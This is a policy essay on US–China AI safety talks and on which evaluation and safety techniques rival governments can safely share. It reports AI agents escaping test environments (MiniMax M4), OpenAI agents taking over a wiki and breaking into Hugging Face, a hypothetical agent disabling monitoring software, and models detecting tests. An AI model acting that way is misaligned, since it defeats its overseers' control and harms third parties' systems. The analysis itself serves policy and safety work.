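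In May 2026, shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing, Xiao Qian of CISS proposed that the governments discuss safety evaluations, terminology and warnings about AI incidents. American officials later put evaluations and warnings on their own agenda. The Track 2 talks in Dubai may have contributed, but these are obvious subjects for such a dialogue, and people who did not attend the talks had also suggested them.

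### Joint tests by the safety institutes

The international network of AI safety institutes began in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025, it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

In the first joint test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes examined the academic knowledge of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B, its ability in several languages and its tendency to make things up when answering from a given text. They learned that small differences in method can change the results. For instance, a model may do better on an exam if the testers first show it a few worked examples. Institutes that don't know about such differences may think they disagree about a model when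 they have only tested it differently.

Singapore then led a test of how well two open models' safeguards work in ten languages. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as violent crime and privacy, and both people and software judged the answers. The languages included Mandarin and Cantonese, but no Chinese institute took part. A third exercise tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, help with fraud or carry out cyberattacks.

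The institutes designed and ran the tests in these exercises together, so they clearly shared test methods and results. But most belonged to governments friendly with one another, and the exercises therefore do not show that the same approach would work between rivals.

China had no official counterpart to the institutes when the network started. Western institutes have tested Chinese models anyway, as Britain and the United States did with Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Moonshot and other Chinese developers could read the published findings, but in a joint test, Chinese evaluators could also have questioned the method and added their own results.

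### China's counterpart to the institutes

China announced its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The most surprising member is a centre for industrial development under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The centre had done little work on AI policy abroad, and may have been included to provide administrative support or represent industry.

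The association's leading figures are Andrew Yao, policy scholar Xue Lan and former vice foreign minister Fu Ying. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Its leaders credibly claim government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish its exact relationship to the government. The arrangement lets Beijing take part in discussions of frontier risks without putting one domestic institution in charge.

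As of June 2025, its main job was to represent China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not seem set up to test frontier models itself, although several of its members ran tests. Singer and colleagues thought the government supported it mainly to gain a place in international discussions, and that the organization's experts were more worried about catastrophic risks than the government was.

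Official testing in China has grown since then. CAICT, a member of the association, runs tests, but it is unclear whether the association itself has taken on any. A British official can therefore go to the association to discuss Chinese policy, but would probably need CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory to compare test scores.

### Geneva and the two-year gap

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. According to *AI Safety in China #5*, another issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, the announcement mentioned the risks of advanced systems. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but did not hold a second round of talks.

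The two delegations wanted to discuss different things. The Americans brought technical experts and wanted a detailed conversation about the most extreme risks. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that foreign ministry officials, not technical experts, led the Chinese side. These officials wanted relief from American export controls, which the American experts had no power to offer. Trump won the presidential election that November, and his administration was less interested in AI safety.

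People disagree about whether the Geneva talks achieved anything. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue* treats this statement as a product of the talks, while ChinaFile concludes that the talks made no meaningful progress. The preparation may have helped, but neither government needed to learn anything about AI to make the statement. The two governments are not known to have exchanged any test methods or results.

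Xi and Trump met in South Korea in autumn 2025, at the time of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #23* described that summit as a sign that talks on AI could resume. In his speech there, Xi repeated China's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would work on development and technical standards as well as rules.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

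Trump and Xi agreed to open a new dialogue on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The Chinese announcement gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals, and that he expected talks to start within four to eight weeks.

The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reports that Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September to discuss trade and AI. China's commerce ministry later said that the first AI dialogue under that mechanism took place during this round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The new dialogue therefore began as part of trade negotiations led by economic officials.

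Xi visited Washington a few days later, and the two governments announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. They are nearly identical, but the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text has "AI". The White House also promised another exchange "by November", and the Chinese government "in November". The two countries agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

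On 11 November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described Bessent's plans for the coming dialogue in Shenzhen. The two sides would share testing methods and set up the direct alert channel. This was the most promising agenda so far for safety researchers, because outsiders could later look for a shared testing method.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, with tariffs, farm exports and Iran also on the agenda. Xi called for coordination against AI security risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told NBC they both wanted "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third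 Summit* (2026). At the summit, Trump also rejected global rules that might hold the technology back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent said in an interview that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That goes well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it is also much vaguer, because a person who approves a list of a thousand targets in one minute is involved in some sense.

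These accounts describe a conversation between two leaders. It is unclear whether a separate session of the dialogue took place in November and, if so, whether technical experts attended. Neither government has published a list of participants or a result, so there is no evidence that the two sides exchanged the testing methods Bessent had mentioned.

### What would count as an incident?

The planned alert channel could provide missing information about accidents and near misses, which companies have good reasons to hide. However, two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

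The escape of MiniMax's model M4 from its test environment shows why the threshold matters. The escape would interest every other developer of AI agents. But it harmed nobody abroad, so it would be reported only if the channel covered near misses as well as emergencies.

A warning from one company to another also has to pass through two governments. Suppose an AI agent at an American laboratory finds a way to disable a widely used kind of monitoring software. The laboratory must tell its government, American officials must decide that staying silent is more dangerous than revealing the method, and Chinese officials must then alert the right companies without giving attackers time to use it. Each step takes time and trust, and people could practise most of them with hypothetical incidents.

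### Doubts about the official talks

Critics quoted by ChinaFile expect little from the new dialogue. They point to Beijing's record in arms control and military communication, and predict that it will use the talks mainly to complain about export controls. The involvement of trade negotiators makes this more likely, since they are the natural audience for such complaints. Some American commentators also fear that Washington will sell China advanced chips in return for safety promises that Washington cannot check.

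So far the Trump administration has kept its chip rules separate from the dialogue with Beijing. It tightened the rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and afterwards Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Beijing took part anyway, which suggests that it values the dialogue for other reasons too, or at least sees no advantage in withdrawing.

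Former American officials give a more self-interested argument for talking. They told Chow that the talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow, 2026). This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it is awkward to make in public. If American officials treat the dialogue as a way to gather intelligence, the Chinese side has a good reason to send diplomats who know little about the technology.

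Both governments are also badly organised for technical talks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies with some role in frontier AI, from the Treasury to the National Security Agency, and finds that none clearly controls model evaluation, release decisions or diplomacy with China. A June 2026 executive order started a classified process for evaluating models' cyber abilities, but the process is voluntary and several agencies are competing to lead it. In China, responsibility is similarly spread across regulators, ministries, security agencies and the armed forces.

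The delegates may therefore not know how to test a model. Bessent can promise to share testing methods, but much of the expertise is at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On the Chinese side, the commerce ministry would have to bring in CAICT, which works under another ministry, or Shanghai AI Laboratory. Adding a few evaluators to each delegation would be an easy improvement on the Geneva talks.

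Several Chinese experts have suggested keeping the agenda small. Xiao, quoted in *China-US launch AI dialogue*, considers a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and prefers narrow subjects where the two countries' interests overlap. One of Xiao's worries is that a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan favours exchanges on incident reports, evaluation methods and the detection of deepfakes, but only if they are reciprocal. Cai thinks that China would not accept a framework defined by the United States alone, and that the discussion should not become an excuse to restrict open models or the movement of scientists.

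In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly before something goes wrong. Regular contact has some value even if the first meetings produce only vague statements, because officials who know one another can check a frightening report by telephone. Such contact doesn't necessarily involve exchanging safety knowledge, but Xiao's proposal for parallel exercises would provide some of both. Evaluators in each country could run the same test on their own models and compare what went wrong, without giving the other side access to them.

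## Which safety techniques rivals can share

A method that makes an AI system safer may also make it more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of alignment training, is the usual example, because a model that follows instructions well is also better at programming, translation and propaganda. Sharing tests carries a different risk. A laboratory that explains how it tests for hacking skill may reveal how it gets the best performance from a model, and a rival could guess what the laboratory's models can do from how difficult the tests are.

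### When safety and capability rise together

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) uses the term "capabilities externalities" for the side effects of safety research on general capabilities. Research on truthfulness can have them, because a model that makes fewer false statements is more useful for almost any job. Research on what people prefer can also have them, since search engines, advertising and machine translation use the same kind of feedback. The paper recommends that safety researchers report their effects on both safety and capabilities, and look for methods that improve safety more than ordinary progress would have.

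*Safetywashing* (2024) measured the overlap between safety and capability benchmarks. It combined the results of dozens of chat models on general tests into a single capability score, which accounted for about 70% of the differences in performance, and compared this score with the models' results on common safety benchmarks. Many of the safety results rose closely with capability, so a developer could improve them just by training a larger model on more data.

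Despite the correlation, some methods can improve a safety score without making a model more capable. A filter that blocks requests for malware, for example, leaves the model behind it unchanged. The study suggests measuring a model's general ability with and without a technique before sharing it. Moonshot's removal of hacking material from its training data would do well on this check, because it lowered the model's score on exploit tasks. A list of exactly what Moonshot removed would be riskier to share, since a rival could use it to train a model that is better at hacking.

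### Four risks in four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues, who provide the most systematic analysis of what rivals can share, distinguish two kinds of cooperation. In coordination, countries pursue a common goal separately, as 27 countries and the European Union promised to do in a ministerial statement at the 2024 Seoul summit. In collaboration, countries work together, as the American and British safety institutes did when they tested an OpenAI model before its release.

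Either kind of cooperation could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including harmful ones. It could also help a rival more than it helps one's own side, which worries the leading country most. Some projects could expose secrets about things other than AI. For example, studying how an AI system might attack a country's digital infrastructure requires detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. Finally, a partner could use the project to cause harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in jointly written software.

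Bucknall and colleagues rate these risks for four areas of safety research:

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Creates openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
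| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They get the lowest risk ratings because they mostly record what all parties already know. Their main danger is political, since governments and companies often use international standards to promote their own interests.

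Verification means checking an existing claim. If a developer says it trained a model on a certain dataset, a verifier only has to confirm or refute that, and so learns much less than someone who has to discover what the training data was. The Open Skies Treaty similarly limited what surveillance flights could reveal. Countries could fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so everyone knew in advance how much detail the flights could record.

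Checking AI is harder to limit in this way. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre may also notice how its security works. A rival that helps design the checking method might include a way to cheat in it, though developing the method in public and paying outsiders to find flaws would make this harder. The technology for checking AI is also immature, and mathematical proofs of safety do not yet work for language models in open-ended use.

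Evaluations are riskier to share because testers need to find the most a model can do, and the methods they use can also improve the model. Telling a language model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A good test of a dangerous ability can also help someone who wants that ability measure their progress. Tests for false or biased statements are much less risky to share, as is research on why test scores are unreliable.

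Testing software is safer infrastructure to share than a computing cluster, because a cluster built for safety experiments could also train a harmful model. The international network of safety institutes used British and Singaporean testing software in its first joint exercise.

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they leave out the benefits of cooperation. This matters because the safest things to share are often the least informative. A protocol that records what both sides know gives away no secrets, but both sides learn little from it. Bucknall and colleagues do not advise against cooperating on evaluations, and the two governments seem to want to try. Bessent's plans for the November talks included an alert channel, which would mainly need agreed protocols, and sharing testing methods, which is riskier.

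*Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) compares more than 40 policy and company documents to find concerns the two countries share. This is a good way to find subjects both sides would be willing to discuss, but it doesn't show which are safe to discuss in detail. Shared wording can also mislead, especially when Chinese documents use *anquan* for both safety and security.

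### A shared test for biological misuse

Suppose the United States and China want a common way to test whether a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Under the categories above, the rules for running the test would count as a protocol, which carries minimal risks. The test questions would count as evaluations, which carry a moderate risk of exposing secrets. The danger therefore depends on how much of the test the two countries share.

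| What one side hands over | What the other side learns | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on who takes part, how long they have and how testers score the results | How to produce comparable results | Very little |
| An outline of how a red team works | What expertise and independence the team needs | Little, if it leaves out the actual prompts |
| Questions and model answers | How the other side measures danger | Specialist knowledge that could help make a weapon |
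| Methods for getting a model's best performance | How to test its own models more thoroughly | Ways to make models more capable |
| Results for a named model | How dangerous that model is | The state of a country's technology, and which model a criminal should choose |

Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, would limit sharing to the first two rows. Singer wants the United States and China to discuss how to organise red teams, but not the prompts those teams use to extract sensitive information or the specialist biology that goes into models. Singer also recommends that American officials prepare with AI companies, which know best what would reveal a secret but have their own interests.

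If each country keeps its test questions secret, the results are hard to compare, because either could set easy questions and announce that its models had passed. The two sides could partly solve this by also testing their models on a shared set of harmless questions about ordinary laboratory work. They could also run the secret tests in a secure computing environment that hides the questions from the model's owner. Early experiments suggest that such environments can keep test data private, according to Bucknall and colleagues, but both governments would still have to trust the hardware and software.

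Sharing results also requires care. If a closed model fails, its developer can fix or withdraw it before telling anyone. If an open-weight model fails after release, naming it warns the public but also shows criminals which model to download. The two governments could describe the type of failure without naming the model, though this would be less useful to people running it.

China would not need American test questions to begin testing, so sharing them for that purpose alone would be a needless risk. Concordia AI has published biology results for one of DeepSeek's models, and Shanghai AI Laboratory has its own tests for extreme risks. Singer reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the laboratory's results resembled Anthropic's. A common testing procedure would add more, because each side could then interpret the other's results.

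### What the nuclear precedent shows

In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Soviet use of the idea would make both countries safer, since an accidental or unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, and it would not make Soviet weapons more powerful. Washington also had no need to inspect Soviet weapons afterwards, because it would lose very little if the Soviet Union ignored the idea.

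In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why countries sometimes share this kind of technology and sometimes withhold it. Bucknall and colleagues use Ding's work to explain the Soviet case. They say both sides could see the benefit, and the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

More complex technology is harder to pass on. A modern lock is part of the weapon's design, so an engineer may be unable to explain how to install it without discussing the weapon. Engineers also have practical knowledge that no manual contains, and the other side can usually learn it only by working with them. Ding argues that sharing complex technology therefore depends much more on trust between the two countries' technical experts.

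American help with securing Russian nuclear materials had that kind of foundation. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites for the Joint Verification Experiment. Some of them stayed in touch. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together to protect plutonium and highly enriched uranium from theft. The United States paid for fences, detectors and better record-keeping at Russian sites. Most of this work ended in 2014, when relations broke down over Ukraine.

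Other attempts achieved less. In the 1990s Chinese weapons scientists asked the United States for help with weapon locks but did not get it. Contacts between the two countries' weapons laboratories then collapsed amid accusations of Chinese spying. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear sites but held back its most sensitive lock technology. Pakistan was cautious too, because accepting more help could have shown the Americans where its weapons were and how they worked.

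ITIF's *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (2025) uses US–Soviet work on nuclear safety as a model for joint AI research, incident reporting and red-team tests. That history supports incident reporting better than joint tests. An accident, a bit like a simple lock, can be described in general terms, but a joint test of a frontier model would require the kind of close technical contact that American and Russian scientists took years to build.

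The comparison with AI is weak in several other ways. Engineers can add a lock to a bomb without increasing its explosive power, but training a model to follow instructions changes what it can do. Governments also owned every nuclear weapon, whereas private companies build the leading AI models. Even if the Chinese government ordered companies to use a safety technique, someone who downloaded an open-weight model could remove the safeguard with further training.

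The simplest AI safety ideas are public. Chinese developers can read about alignment training and data filtering in published papers, so a government would reveal little by describing them. Much of what remains private is practical knowledge, which Ding's research suggests is the hardest kind to transfer. Unlike Russia, which needed American funds to protect its nuclear sites in the 1990s, large Chinese AI companies can pay for their own safety work.

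### The case against sharing

*Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, makes a forceful case for distrust. It holds that the Chinese Communist Party does not respect the boundaries between the state, the armed forces and private companies. If so, anything an American laboratory tells a Chinese company about testing or training could reach the Chinese military. The report considers models from at least seven Chinese developers a national security concern.

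Safety work can strengthen a rival. The best evidence is that alignment training makes models more useful and that methods for testing models' limits can improve performance. The American lead is also small enough that a mistake could erase it. In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3% behind American ones on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). But the smaller gap also means that China has less to learn from American methods, while the United States can learn more from Chinese ones.

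CNAS also cites an American government test from September 2025, in which agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American models. The result is serious, but it is over a year old, and Concordia AI has since found a newer DeepSeek model much safer than its predecessor. The result also doesn't settle whether to share safety techniques with Chinese developers. It could suggest that they are careless and untrustworthy, or that everyone would benefit if they learned how to make their agents resist such instructions.

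CNAS wants the US government to publish its assessments of Chinese models within 72 hours of each model's release. The assessments would help American users, but Chinese developers could also read them and fix the faults they describe. Even a policy based on distrust would therefore share some safety knowledge with a rival.

Neither side can easily check the other's promises. At a Brookings Institution event in October 2026, James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, rejected arms control as a framework for AI at this stage. According to China Daily, he cited a lack of the necessary data and differences in how the two countries see the risks. A government can count missiles by satellite, but it can't tell that way whether a company ran a safety test. This is a strong objection to trading safety promises for something valuable, but it matters less when a country shares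 a technique it wants its rival to use anyway, as the United States did with nuclear locks.

Chinese officials raised chip controls in Geneva in 2024, so there is some basis for the fear that Washington will trade advanced chips for safety promises. Singer, who supports talks, thinks the United States should reject any such deal.

Events in 2026 are somewhat reassuring on this point. The American proposal for an incident alert system left out chip controls, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. China agreed to a channel a few days later. But the channel requires little of China. SCSP (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, notes that neither government agreed to slow anything down. Beijing might ask for more in return if Washington wanted inspections or limits on open models.

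China also has reasons to distrust safety talks. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV warned that the talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology. The American argument that talks provide intelligence on China would do little to calm that fear. Chow reports that Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, spoke of exploiting the vulnerabilities that talks might reveal.

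### The case for sharing

AI accidents have already crossed borders. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (Khalid, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 OpenAI's agents turned a disused German software wiki into a message board and posted there about 18,000 times. Later, nearly 700 of the company's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Neither incident involved a Chinese model or company. Both show that even a leading American developer can lose control of its agents on other people's systems, and the next target could be in China.

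Sharing techniques might not have prevented the accidents, since OpenAI already had access to its own safety methods. The clearest beneficiaries of a prompt warning would have been the victims and other developers. Website owners could have looked for similar activity, and a Chinese company building agents could have checked whether its own were doing the same thing.

Rivals also have reason to share safeguards against misuse, since a poorly safeguarded model may harm people anywhere. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) starts from this concern. Shared safeguards help less with models that users can alter than with hosted services, though data filtering may help with both.

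Supporters also point out that most safety research is public. ETO counted thousands of safety papers from each country, many with code or data. Repeating their contents at an official meeting would give a rival little new information. Experts could still help by explaining which published methods had worked in practice, although the most useful explanations might also be the most sensitive.

Keeping useful safety methods secret has drawbacks too. If an American company finds a cheap way to stop agents from leaving their test environments and tells nobody, it may gain a small commercial advantage, but Chinese developers will go on releasing agents without that protection. When a method mainly prevents accidents and adds little capability, the country where it was invented probably gains more from publishing it than from keeping it secret.

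### Exchange without a treaty

Several specialists favour exchanges that do not depend on trust or binding limits. Lewis suggested standards, principles and guidelines, which fit the protocols that Bucknall and colleagues rate as least risky. Sheehan (2026) argues for "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. At the Brookings event, Sheehan described the best near-term result as something between cooperation and unrestrained competition.

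Sheehan suggested that experts compare how they evaluate loss of control, test models that can tell they are being tested, and build test environments that can contain a model. Chinese and American researchers already publish on the second topic, so it would be a good place to start. A Chinese team could tell an American one that a test had produced misleading scores and still keep its model and the test questions private. Work on containment needs more care, because a detailed account of how a model escaped could help someone repeat the escape.

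Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing" of incidents, China Daily reports. The two governments would begin with limited information, including cases that are already public, and share more over time. The escape of MiniMax's M4 and the takeover of the German wiki would both be suitable, because discussing them would reveal no new secrets. American export rules generally don't cover published material, so these discussions should also raise fewer legal problems than private technical help to a listed Chinese company.
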